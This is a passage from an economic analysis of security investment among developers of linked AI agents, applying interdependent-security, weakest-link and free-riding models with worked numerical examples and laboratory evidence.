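In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that firms spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. In Bono's model, the attacker and the defender both invest in AI. The attacker's investment makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's tools less effective, for example by finding ways to evade a detector. This second effect is the adversarial discount. Because of it, the attacker gains more from investing when the defender has deployed more, so heavy spending on defence can provoke more spending on attack.

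The model's main result is that having many entry points helps the attacker less when a warning at one is useful at the others. A defender with many entry points may have to divide a fixed capacity for analysing warnings among them. Bono measures the attacker's advantage as the effect of a little more attack spending on the chance of a breach, relative to the effect of a little more defence spending. With ten entry points, this advantage is ten times as large as with one if warnings at one entry point don't help at the others, but only about 1.8 times as large if a warning is half as useful elsewhere as where it arose. If a warning is fully useful everywhere, the number of entry points makes no difference.

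Bono then extends this reasoning to many organisations. Each firm's private defence works partly by diverting attackers to other targets, so firms buy too much of it. Shared warnings help every firm that receives them, but the firm that shares them gets only a fraction of the benefit, so firms share too little. In the Lisbon booking, the travel developer might notice that its fare-search tool had changed the account to pay. Quickly warning the payments developer could save that developer far more than it saved the travel developer.

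Bono acknowledges that this conclusion about many defenders is an economic argument, not a formal result, since the proofs cover only one attacker and one defender. The argument that defenders share too little is more convincing, because it requires only that the benefits of sharing spread to others. The argument that they spend too much on private defence also requires diversion to be strong, and the results from de Witte and colleagues suggest that it may not be when firms share a lot of sensitive information. Bono also notes that shared detection has limited value in supply chains, because a supplier's compromise can reach customers automatically, and shared warnings help only to catch what the attacker does next.

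### What an assessor has to estimate

To use the model, an assessor needs estimates of v, the developer's own loss, the losses of others, and the effect of spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* applies a practical method to a hypothetical appliance maker. The firm values each set of data, estimates the chance that it will be breached, and multiplies the two. It then adds protection to each set $1 million at a time, as long as the next million would save more than it costs.

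The probability v is hard to estimate because it depends partly on other developers' security. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its underinvestment theorem on this interdependence. The probability also changes over time. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model attacks that come in bursts and defences that become obsolete. In one of their simulations, the base rate is 27 attacks a year, but each attack makes others more likely for a while, so the long-run average is 67.5. A developer that estimated its risk during a quiet spell would therefore spend less than is best even for itself. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues found that budgets which respond to recent attacks do better than a fixed one, but also noted a lack of public data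 on losses.

The next table shows how errors in the losses and in α affect the assistant's result. In the rows where losses change, the developer's loss and everyone else's change by the same factor.

| Assumption | Developer's best spending | Social optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $607,000 | $1,314,000 | $707,000 |
| Losses half as large | $400,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
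| Losses twice as large | $900,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| α half as large | $800,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| α twice as large | $450,000 | $950,000 | $500,000 |

Errors in estimating the losses matter less than one might expect, again because the optimum depends on the square root of the losses. This helps because the losses of others are usually the hardest to observe. If those losses were anywhere from $10 million to $90 million instead of $30 million, the social optimum would be between $900,000 and about $2.1 million. The developer's $607,000 would be too low throughout that range.

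The shape of the breach function can matter more. With Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(αz + 1), and the same values of v, L and α, the developer's best spending is about $512,000 and the social optimum is about $712,000, a shortfall of only $200,000. Under this formula, each dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, so the best spending rises only modestly when the loss is much larger.

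Firms have no standard way to measure α, but tests of particular controls can help them estimate it. In the screening test of Agent Cards described earlier, the strongest model let through 7.7% of attacks, or about one in 13. If using it properly cost $200,000 a year, α for that type of attack would be about 0.00006. This would overstate α for the assistant as a whole, because attackers can also use routes that card screening doesn't cover.

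An error in α can push spending either way. In the table, a less effective control calls for more spending because the developer needs more of it to get the same protection. But if α is low enough, the control is not worth buying. At an α of 0.0000002 per dollar, the assistant's developer would do best to spend nothing, while the social optimum would be $5 million. Spending that amount would leave the developer and everyone else a combined $5 million better off.

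## Testing whether each developer's choice depends on the others

The assistant's developer could calculate the best amount to spend because the probability of a breach was fixed in the model. In a network, that probability depends partly on what other developers do, and their choices may depend on what this developer does. A developer might then refuse a control today but buy it once its partners had, and a small intervention could be enough to secure the whole network. But if a developer's choice doesn't depend on its partners, it will keep refusing until someone changes the price of the control or the loss the developer faces without it.

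### The airline baggage game

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, began with airlines. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but almost no airline had time to screen bags transferred from other carriers. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to Heal and Kunreuther's *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, terrorists had checked in the bag containing the bomb with Malta Airlines, which had minimal security, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. Kunreuther and Heal call this kind of problem interdependent security, meaning that the value of a firm's own protection depends on whether others protect themselves.

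In their game, two identical firms each decide whether to buy protection at a cost of c, without consulting each other. A firm without protection has a probability p of suffering a loss L that starts with itself, and a probability q of passing such a loss to the other firm. Protection removes all the risk that starts with the firm that buys it, but none of the risk that comes from the other firm. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

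We can replace the airlines with the assistant's developer and the payments developer and keep the paper's numbers: p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, with amounts in thousands of dollars a year. The table shows each developer's expected cost, including protection and losses. Kunreuther and Heal subtract the same amounts from each firm's income.

| | Payments developer invests | Payments developer does not invest |
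|---|---|---|
| Assistant's developer invests | Each pays c = 185 | Assistant's developer: c + qL = 285; payments developer: pL = 200 |
| Assistant's developer does not invest | Assistant's developer: pL = 200; payments developer: c + qL = 285 | Each loses pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If the payments developer invests, the assistant's developer pays c with protection and expects to lose pL without it, so it invests if c is less than pL, which is 200. If the payments developer does not invest, the assistant's developer has an expected cost of c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. Subtracting qL from both shows that it invests if c < pL − pqL, or c < pL(1 − q), where pL(1 − q) is 180.

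The threshold is 20 lower in the second case because attacks can come through both developers in the same year. Protection against one of them is then wasted, since the other causes the loss anyway.

If protection costs less than 180, investing is a dominant strategy, meaning each developer invests whatever the other does. If it costs more than 200, not investing is dominant. Between 180 and 200, which includes the actual cost of 185, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. Each developer would save 95 if they moved from the second equilibrium, where each loses 280, to the first, where each pays 185. But a developer that invests alone pays 285, which is 5 more than it loses when neither invests, so neither has a reason to invest first.

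At a cost of 220, both developers would be better off if they both invested than if neither did, but each would do better by not investing, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example in which none of four developers would buy a $60,000 control. A believable promise from one developer to invest would give the other a reason to follow at a cost of 185, but not at 220.

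### One partner or many

The effect of adding more firms depends on how many of them a single failure can harm. A bomb destroys one plane, so in the airline version an unscreened bag goes to only one of the n − 1 other airlines, and each has a q/(n − 1) chance of receiving it. If no other airline invests, the expected loss they impose on any one airline is:

X = [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^(n − 1)] × L

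An airline will invest in security even if no other airline does when the cost, c, is less than p(L − X). Here p is the probability that its own lack of security causes it a loss, L is the size of that loss, and X is the expected loss it faces from the other airlines' lack of security. With two airlines, X is 100 and the threshold is 180. With ten, X is about 95.7 and the threshold is 180.9, and adding more airlines barely raises it further.

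A computer virus, by contrast, can copy itself to every machine it reaches. If each of the n − 1 other firms can independently infect a given firm with probability q, the threshold becomes:

pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

With 20 firms, the threshold is 200 × 0.9^19, or about 27. A firm with 19 unprotected partners would refuse protection costing 30, even though it would pay up to 200 if all 19 were protected. As the number of firms grows, the threshold approaches zero.

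Links between AI agents can spread harm to just one firm or to many. When the travel agent passes on a false account number, the money leaves through one payments agent, and the other firms that make payments agents lose nothing. The tokens stolen from Drift gave access to accounts at hundreds of companies, and using one did not stop the attacker from using the rest.

The threshold falls to 27 only if there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 19 partners will infect the firm. If each partner had a 1% chance of infecting it instead of 10%, the threshold would be 165. If the 19 relied on the same supplier and always failed together, the threshold would stay at 180, because the firm would face one 10% risk instead of 19 separate ones. An assessor should therefore estimate the total chance of harm from all partners, since the number of partners can be a poor substitute.

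### Tipping and critical coalitions

When there are two equilibria, some firms can sometimes move the rest from the bad one to the good one by investing in security. This is called tipping, because once enough firms have invested, the rest follow.

In this version of the 20-firm example, protection costs 150. If nobody invests, each firm has an 89% chance of a loss and expects to lose 892. If everybody invests, each pays 150. But the first firm to invest would pay 150 for protection worth only 27 to it. Each further investor removes one source of infection, which makes protection more valuable to the others. After 16 firms have invested, each of the remaining four still has three unprotected partners, so protection is worth 200 × 0.9³, or about 146, to it, and it doesn't invest. If a 17th firm does invest, the other three each have only two unprotected partners. Protection is then worth 162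 to each of them, so they all invest.

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, define a critical coalition as a group whose decision to invest leads all the others to follow. The coalition is minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. Here any 17 of the 20 firms form a minimal critical coalition, so someone would have to persuade 85% of the network before the rest would invest without being persuaded.

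A network can be much easier to tip toward investing in protection when its firms differ. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, three firms share a computer network, and a loss would cost each of them 1,000. Two firms each have a 10% chance of starting an infection that reaches everyone, while the third has a 50% chance. Protection costs the two safer firms 85 each. While the third firm is unprotected, neither will pay more than 50 for protection, even if the other has already invested. If the third firm invests, each will pay up to 90, so both buy protection.

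If protection cost one of the two safer firms 95 instead of 85, the firms would invest in a cascade, one after another. The third firm's investment would lead the firm with a cost of 85 to invest. That would raise the last firm's threshold to 100, above its cost of 95, so it would invest too.

Heal and Kunreuther proved that when each firm is equally likely to infect all its partners, a minimal critical coalition smaller than the whole group consists of the firms that impose the largest external costs. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they found that the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest to bring in. In the Lisbon booking, the assistant's developer is the obvious candidate because its product links to all three others. However, the firm that can tip a network may have no reason to do so. In the three-firm example, the riskiest firm's own costs are high enough that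 it won't invest unless something outside the game, such as a payment or a regulation, changes its incentives.

### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions with paid volunteers, most of them students. (They have also run many experiments on the related minimum-effort game, in which a group's result depends on its lowest contributor.) *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) reports the largest of the experiments on interdependent security, in which 520 participants played in pairs for ten rounds at a time. Investing cost 12 units. If only one player invested, each lost 10, and the investor also bore the cost of investing. If neither invested, each lost 16. A purely selfish player therefore always did better by not investing, although both players did better when both invested than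 when neither did.

With these certain losses, players invested 57% of the time. In versions where chance decided whether a loss occurred but average losses were about the same, the rate fell to 31% when players could see their partner's choice and 35% when they could not. One reason was that players who skipped protection and escaped a loss were less likely to reciprocate a partner's investment. Players also invested more when losses were frequent and small than when they were rare and large, with rates of 41% and 26% at the two extremes. Serious breaches are closer to the rare and large kind, so the result is a bad sign for voluntary cooperation between developers. It provides little evidence about tipping, though, because this game had only one equilibrium.

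Other experiments used games with two equilibria. *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) found that players who chose simultaneously often failed to coordinate. They did better when they could decide who moved first, and when each player could prevent the largest single threat it faced by investing.

In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) put 95 students into groups of five or seven. In the basic seven-player game, investing cost 4 cents, reduced the chance of losing 24 cents, and was worthwhile only if at least five of the other six players also invested. The groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds. Players weren't any more likely to invest after a round in which investing would have been the best choice. They responded to their own bad luck, and those who hadn't invested were about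 9 percentage points more likely to do so after a loss.

Shafran also compared two subsidies. Halving the price for everyone raised the rate of investment from about 37% to 63%. Paying the full price for two members, in the hope that the rest would then invest too, raised the others' rate by only 6 to 9 percentage points, and the effect was not always statistically significant.

Gong, Heal and colleagues had more success with a similar idea in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (2011). They had 48 groups of six people play 20 rounds each. Investing cost 32 units and a loss cost 100. A player broke even by investing if four of the other five invested, and gained if all five did. In some groups, two members paid only 10 units to invest, which made investing worthwhile for them whatever the others did.

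When chance decided the losses, 6 of the 12 groups with a subsidy ended with at least five-sixths of choices going to investment, compared with 2 of the 10 groups without one. The difference is large, but with so few groups, a gap at least this large in the subsidy's favour would appear about 16% of the time even if the subsidy had no effect. The average rate of investment was also higher with the subsidy, at 79% against 71%, although part of that difference came from the subsidised players themselves. The rate was still 79% in the 20 rounds after the subsidy ended. When losses were certain, the rate fell from 74% to 68% after the subsidy ended, and a survey suggested that more of those players had seen the lower price as the only reason to invest.

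The two experiments probably had different results because subsidising two members could give a typical player enough investing partners to break even in Gong and colleagues' random-loss game, but not in Shafran's. Without subsidies, a typical player had three or four investing partners in Gong and colleagues' game and needed four, compared with about two in Shafran's game, where five were needed. If the same is true of developers, persuading one or two of them to invest will help only when the network is already close to its tipping point.

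Students playing for small sums are an imperfect guide to how firms behave. Developers can negotiate, sign contracts and drop a careless partner, which should make coordination easier. But they may judge security by recent luck, as the players did. If so, a developer that has gone several years without a breach will see little reason to invest.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

The game assumes identical firms, but in the table of links drawn up earlier, an attack has a 50% chance of crossing from the assistant to the payments agent and only a 5% chance of crossing back. If each developer has a 20% chance of letting an attack in, q is 0.10 for the payments developer and 0.01 for the assistant's developer. The lower threshold for the assistant's developer is then 198, so it will buy protection at 185 whatever the payments developer does. The payments developer, now with a protected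 partner, will also buy protection, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists.

Differences in the size of the loss can have the opposite effect. Suppose the travel developer has the same 20% chance of a loss but would lose only 300, because most of the damage falls on others. Its upper threshold is 60 (20% of 300), so it will refuse protection that costs 185 even if every partner has bought it. No critical coalition can lead it to buy protection unless its costs or losses change.

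Perfect protection is also unrealistic. In the screening test of Agent Cards, the best model caught 92.3% of attacks. If the control in the two-developer game were equally effective, each developer would invest only at a cost below about 183, even if the other had also invested. At a cost of 185, neither would invest, although if both did, each one's total cost, including the remaining losses, would fall from 280 to about 208. The control's small failure rate thus turns a coordination problem, which a promise to invest could solve, into a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer would be better off breaking that promise.

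An even more important assumption is that a firm's protection does nothing about harm from its partners. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) use a more general version of the model to show that tipping is impossible if a firm's protection blocks everything its partners might send. El Al, the one airline they knew of that had long screened transferred bags, was in this position. With such protection, any given set of costs leads to only one kind of outcome, and each firm has less reason to invest when its partners do, because they send it less harm.

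Many controls on links fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of harm from a partner that the control blocks. Heal and Kunreuther's general formula then gives a threshold of pL + (s − p)qL when the partner is unprotected. The partner's carelessness discourages investment if s is less than p and encourages it if s is greater. The next table applies this formula to the two developers, assuming that the control still removes all the risk that starts with its buyer.

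| What the control does | Highest cost worth paying if the partner is protected | Highest cost worth paying if the partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks none of the partner's harm | 200 | 180 |
| Blocks none of it, but repeated losses add up | 200 | 200 |
| Blocks half of it | 200 | 230 |
| Blocks all of it | 200 | 280 |

When the travel developer reviews updates to its fare-search tool, it removes one of its own risks but remains exposed to whatever the assistant sends, so that control belongs in the top row. When the payments developer checks who owns an account before paying, it stops false account numbers from any source, so that control is closer to the bottom row. Even a modest filter can reverse the effect. If p is 20% and a control catches 25.8% of attacks from the partner, the rate of the weakest model in the Agent Card test, the control is worth slightly more with a careless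 partner than with a careful one.

Larger networks need better filters. Among the 20 firms, a control that also blocked 25.8% of the harm from each partner would be worth 123 to a firm whose partners were all unprotected, far more than 27 but still below the cost of 150. If it blocked 92.3%, it would be worth about 755, and no firm would need to wait for the others.

The second row of the table covers losses that can happen more than once. If the payments developer refunds $420 because of its own mistake and another $420 because of the assistant's, it loses $840. These losses don't overlap, so protection against its own mistakes is worth the same whatever its partner does. The two developers therefore have no coordination problem, as in some rival models of connected firms. Refunds and staff time mostly add up in this way, as did the losses in the earlier four-developer example. The original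 game better fits damage that a firm can suffer only once, such as the theft of its whole customer database or a bankruptcy.

Kunreuther and Heal also assume that a dangerous bag changes airlines only once. The Lockerbie bag changed planes twice, and the false account number in the Lisbon booking also crossed more than one link. If the assistant's developer reviews its own tools but lets the assistant forward whatever the travel agent sends, the payments developer is still exposed to the travel developer's lapses. The assistant could tip the network only if its developer also screened what the assistant passed on.

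Attackers who look for the weakest target would make tipping easier. As more firms invest, attackers turn to the rest, and *You Only Die Once* shows that this gives the remaining firms another reason to protect themselves.

Finally, both developers are assumed to know the risks and costs exactly. The two-developer game has two equilibria only when the control costs between 180 and 200, and small errors can put a developer outside that range. If p were 0.22 instead of 0.20, the range would start at 198, and both developers would invest at a cost of 185 without any encouragement. If p were 0.18, the range would end at 180, and neither would invest at 185. No developer can estimate its chance of a breach that precisely, so the assistant's developer could easily mistake one case for another. Asking the developer how much it would pay for the control if all its partners already had it, and how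 much if none did, may be more reliable than using its estimate of p.

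## Working out whose effort decides the security of the whole

The way partners' efforts combine determines how much a developer would pay for a control when all its partners have it, and how much when none do. A single careless firm may undo everyone else's work, or the most careful one may be enough to protect them all. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) takes three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared in 1983 and applies them to computer systems.

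In the weakest-link case, security depends on the lowest effort in the group. Anderson (*Economics*, 2020) retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. A credential that several developers share can work the same way. If an assistant, a payments agent and a travel agent from different developers all use the same key to a customer's account, a thief who knows which developer guards it worst has to steal only that developer's copy.

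In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Suppose the developers pool their logs and each pays analysts to search them for signs of an attack. An hour of searching is equally useful whichever firm pays for it.

In the best-shot case, security depends on the highest effort. If all the developers build on the same open-source code, one thorough review that finds a flaw and gets it fixed protects everybody. A less thorough review of the same code adds nothing.

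In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore write that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing may depend on the total effort of all the testers. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers. By the same reasoning, a network of agents should have few firms holding any shared key and many contributing to monitoring.

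### When private effort falls short

In Varian's model, all the developers depend on one system that either works or fails. P is the probability that it works, v is what a developer gains if it does, and c is what a unit of effort costs that developer. P′ is the rate at which P rises with effort, and it shrinks as effort grows.

Under total effort, a developer keeps adding effort as long as v × P′ is greater than c. The developer with the lowest c/v is willing to go furthest, and once it has, the others free-ride because they have no reason to add anything. For the group, the last unit of effort should satisfy V × P′ = c, where V is the sum of all the developers' gains and c is the lowest unit cost among them. V is larger than any single developer's v, so P′ must be smaller at the social optimum than in equilibrium, which means total effort must be higher. Private effort therefore falls short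 unless the system isn't worth protecting at all. The wrong developer may also do the work, because the one with the most to gain isn't necessarily the one with the lowest costs.

In the weakest-link case, effort above the group's minimum is wasted, so no developer exceeds it. Each developer will match the others up to the point where P′ equals its own c/v. Any common level of effort from zero to the lowest of these points is a Nash equilibrium. In the best of these equilibria, P′ equals the highest c/v in the group. At the social optimum, all developers raise effort together, so P′ equals the sum of their costs divided by the sum of their gains. This is the average of the developers' c/v ratios, weighted by their gains, so it equals the highest ratio only if all the ratios are the same.

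Contrary to a common belief, identical developers can therefore reach the optimum under weakest link without outside help, however many there are. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, describe the weakest link as the public-goods problem that security professionals recognise most easily, and Anderson ranks it as the least efficient of the three cases. A weakest-link system may well be less secure than the others, but that doesn't show its developers spend too little. Varian proved that even the optimum is less secure under weakest link than under total effort, because every developer has to pay for each improvement, whereas under total effort only the one with the lowest costs does.

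When security depends on the weakest link, developers therefore underinvest only if they are unequal or fail to coordinate on the best equilibrium. Not knowing one another's costs can be enough to cause underinvestment. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that when each participant knows only its own cost, even the best equilibrium is inefficient, although all the participants start out alike.

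*Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues) gives a formula for the effect of such doubts. Suppose protection costs $50,000 and is useless unless every firm has it. Firms' expected losses are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, and each of a firm's 11 partners buys protection if its own expected loss exceeds the cost. Each partner then has a 95% chance of buying, but the chance that all 11 do is only 57%. The firm will therefore buy protection only if its own expected loss exceeds about $88,000.

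### Three developers with unequal costs

Suppose the developers of the assistant, the payments agent and the travel agent share a key, and P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort among them. Each developer gains 10 if nobody steals the key this year. All amounts are in units of $100,000. A unit of effort costs the assistant and payments developers 1 each and the travel developer 4, perhaps because the travel agent's software is older.

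With this formula, P′ is e^(−x), which is also the probability of failure. The travel developer stops when 10e^(−x) = 4, so in the best equilibrium the probability of failure is 40% and that of success is 60%. At the optimum, the group's gain of 30 and combined unit cost of 6 give 30e^(−x) = 6, so the probability of success rises to 80%.

Suppose instead that the three developers pool their monitoring, so that x is the sum of their efforts. The two developers with low costs stop adding effort when 10e^(−x) = 1, which gives a success rate of 90%. They can split the work in any way, and the travel developer contributes nothing. At the optimum, 30e^(−x) = 1 and the success rate is about 97%.

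| | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the best equilibrium | 60% | 90% |
| Success at the social optimum | 80% | 97% |
| Group's net gain in the best equilibrium | 12.50 | 24.70 |
| Group's net gain at the social optimum | 14.34 | 25.60 |

Here, the group's loss from underinvestment is 1.84 under weakest link and 0.90 under total effort, so the common belief is right in this case. That result depends on how unequal the developers' unit costs are. If the travel developer's unit cost were 1, like the others', the weakest-link loss would be zero and the total-effort loss would still be 0.90. The weakest-link loss is larger only when the travel developer's unit cost exceeds about 2.8.

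The number of developers matters too. With 20 identical developers, each with a gain of 10 and a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium success rate would be 90% under both weakest link and total effort. That would be optimal under weakest link, but the optimum under total effort would be 99.5%, because all 20 developers would benefit from each hour of monitoring. If costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include a developer with very high costs, which lowers security under weakest link. It is also more likely to include one with very low costs, which raises security under total effort.

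Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort. The success rates in this example are the same, but the work is divided differently. If the three developers need a review of their common code, one of the two with low costs will do all of it for a net gain of 6.70, while the other does nothing and gains 9, so each would prefer to wait for the other. If the travel developer's unit cost were 1.2 instead of 4, that developer could end up as the only reviewer. Its review would succeed 88% of the time, and another developer would have to spend 2.30 on a better review to gain an extra 0.20.

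Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers in this position share the cost in proportion to their expected losses. Suppose a review costs $120,000 and would save three developers $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000. None would buy it alone, but all would gain if they paid $60,000, $36,000 and $24,000.

### Paying, equipping or dropping the weak developer

In the shared-key example, moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum requires each developer to raise its effort from 0.92 to 1.61. Each then gains 2 from the higher chance of success. The extra effort costs the assistant and payments developers 0.69 each, leaving each about 1.31 better off. It costs the travel developer 2.77, leaving it about 0.77 worse off. The other two could therefore make all three better off by paying the travel developer a total of between 0.77 and 2.61, suitably split between them.

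The payment has to depend on the travel developer's effort, because a developer that already has the money has no more reason to make the effort than before. If its partners paid half of its unit cost, it would choose the optimal effort of 1.61. But paying half the cost of all its effort would cost them 3.22, which is more than they would gain. If they paid half the cost of only the effort above 0.92, they would pay 1.39, and each of the three developers would be 0.61 better off.

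This arrangement works only if the partners can observe the travel developer's effort, for example by checking its records of update reviews. The travel developer also has a reason to understate how much it would have done anyway. Neither partner would pay the full 1.39 alone, since each gains only 1.31, so they have to agree on how to split it.

Shared tooling lowers the cost of effort instead of compensating for it. Suppose the assistant's developer has software for reviewing tool updates, and sharing it would cut the travel developer's unit cost from 4 to 2. The travel developer would then choose the effort that gives 80% success without any payment. The three developers would gain a combined 5.06, including 2.45 for the travel developer, before subtracting the cost of adapting the software. However, a flaw in the shared software could expose all of them at once.

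The partners could also exclude the travel developer. The next table compares the remedies, assuming the assistant and the payments agent would be just as valuable to their developers without the travel agent.

| | Net gain of the assistant's and payments developers (each) | Net gain of the travel developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 5.08 | 2.33 | 12.50 |
| Optimum without payment | 6.39 | 1.56 | 14.34 |
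| Optimum, with half the extra effort paid for | 5.70 | 2.95 | 14.34 |
| Shared tool (before its cost) | 6.39 | 4.78 | 17.56 |
| Travel developer excluded | 6.70 | 0 | 13.39 |

The other two developers do better by excluding the travel developer than by paying it, although exclusion leaves the group as a whole worse off. If their threat to exclude it is believable, the travel developer could even pay them instead. It could raise its effort to 1.61, pay each partner 0.31 in compensation for not excluding it, and still keep 0.95.

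In practice, an assistant that can't book travel is probably less useful. If dropping the travel agent reduced each remaining developer's gain from 10 to below about 8.9, they would do better to pay for the extra effort than to exclude it. Below about 8.2, they would rather accept 60% success than exclude it, so the travel developer would have little reason to fear exclusion. If an equally useful travel developer with lower costs exists, switching to it would avoid this loss.

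A developer can also become the weak link because it has another way to limit its own losses. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish protection, which lowers everyone's risk of a breach, from self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces only the buyer's own loss. If the travel developer halved its own loss through self-insurance, it would gain only 5 from keeping the key safe and would stop adding effort when 5e^(−x) = 4. The success rate would fall from 60% to 20%, and each partner's net gain would fall from 5.08 to 1.78. An assessor who sees a developer limiting its own losses should therefore check whether it is also putting less effort into the protection that others rely on.

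### Reaching the best equilibrium

These calculations assume that the developers reach the best weakest-link equilibrium, which happens only if each expects the others to make the same effort. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments testing whether people manage this. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiments in detail.

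Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. All the students had the same costs and gains, so the best equilibrium was also the social optimum.

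The groups didn't reach it. Choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. But after they restored the original cost, 84% of the students reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

Some of these students then played the same game in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort showed no clear trend when partners changed each round.

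Group size matters so much partly because students in larger groups need more confidence in each of the others. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would earn a student more on average only if the chance that everybody else chose 7 was above 50%. A student therefore needs to be only 50% confident in a single partner, but about 95% confident in each of 14 others who choose independently. By the same calculation, four developers sharing a key would each need to be about 79% confident in each of the other three.

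*When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that other researchers have repeated the collapse with groups as small as six. It nevertheless concludes that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because so many changes prevent it. Lowering the cost of effort helps, as does letting people announce their intentions. In one experiment, groups that started small and grew slowly kept their effort high, provided that newcomers learned the group's history. In two others, charging people to take part eliminated the failure, presumably because nobody would pay to join a group they expected to do badly.

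Developers can use most of these methods, so the collapse among silent students probably overstates how much difficulty developers would have. But Devetag and Ortmann also acknowledge that researchers have done little to check whether these games resemble real situations. Better coordination can bring developers no further than the best equilibrium. For the three developers sharing a key, that equilibrium gives 60% success, because the travel developer's cost would still be high even if they all trusted each other.

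It can also help if developers choose their effort in sequence. Varian showed that a weakest-link group will reach the best equilibrium if one developer chooses first and the others can see its choice, because the first developer knows that the others will match its effort up to their own limits. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants move in sequence, and their results were consistent with the theory's prediction that free-riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

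Under total effort, however, letting one developer move first can reduce security. Suppose the assistant's developer, with a unit cost of 1, shares monitoring with one other developer, whose unit cost is 2. If they choose at the same time, the assistant's developer does all the work and success is 90%. If the assistant's developer can visibly commit to doing nothing, the other will do enough for 80% success. The assistant's developer then gains 8 instead of 6.70, so it will choose to do nothing. Asking the largest firm to announce its security budget first is therefore a good idea for a shared key but risky for shared monitoring.

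### Links that mix the three types

To classify a link, an assessor can imagine one developer at a time raising its effort while the others keep theirs the same. If only the least careful developer can reduce the chance of a loss this way, it is a weakest-link case. If the same extra effort helps equally whoever makes it, it is a total-effort case. If extra effort helps only when it exceeds the highest effort any developer already makes, it is a best-shot case.

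Whose effort decides the security of the whole depends on how attackers and defenders behave as well as on what the developers share. Suppose three developers hold the same key, and an attacker tries to steal each copy in turn. If the developers stop 60%, 90% and 90% of attempts, the key stays safe 48.6% of the time. Raising the weakest developer's rate to 70% would increase this to 56.7%. Raising one of the others to 100% instead would increase it to 54%. Economists call this a weaker link, because effort above the minimum still has some value. It becomes a pure weakest link only if the attacker can identify the weakest developer and doesn't need to try the others.

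Reviews of shared code vary in a similar way. If two developers search independently and each has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%. This is closer to the total-effort case, because the second search adds to the first. If both run the same scanner, they will find the same flaws and the second search adds nothing, as in the best-shot case.

An assessor should also check who is harmed when the least careful developer fails. If an attacker harms only the easiest target, firms may spend too much on diverting attacks to others, like the two rival travel developers in the earlier example. Grossklags and colleagues call this a weakest-target game and found that firms in it usually spend more than the social optimum. Spending might therefore need to rise in one network and fall in another, even if both look equally exposed to their least careful developer.

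Many links have several layers of defence, which may be of different types. The best approach is to classify each layer separately, then compare how much improving each would cost and how much it would reduce losses. Suppose an attacker needs to steal the shared key and also get past the pooled monitoring. With the equilibrium success rates from the three-developer example, the chance of a loss is 40% × 10%, or 4%. Raising protection of the key to 80% would cost the group 4.16 and reduce this chance to 2%. Raising monitoring to 97% would cost only 1.10 and reduce it to about 1.3%.

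The assessor might have concentrated on the travel developer because it was obviously the weakest link, but paying for more monitoring would have cost about a quarter as much and prevented more losses. This comparison assumes that the two layers fail independently. A thief using a genuine key may look like an ordinary customer in the logs. If the analysts missed half of such thefts however hard they searched, only better protection of the key could prevent that half.

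## Finding which developers underinvest most

A developer with a badly guarded copy of a shared key is fairly easy to spot. But when a compromise can cross several links, it is harder to tell whose security investment falls furthest below the social optimum, because some of the damage reaches firms that the developer has never dealt with. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a formula for each firm's shortfall. They wrote it for financial firms, but the reasoning applies to any firms whose systems can infect one another.

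### The theorem and the four developers

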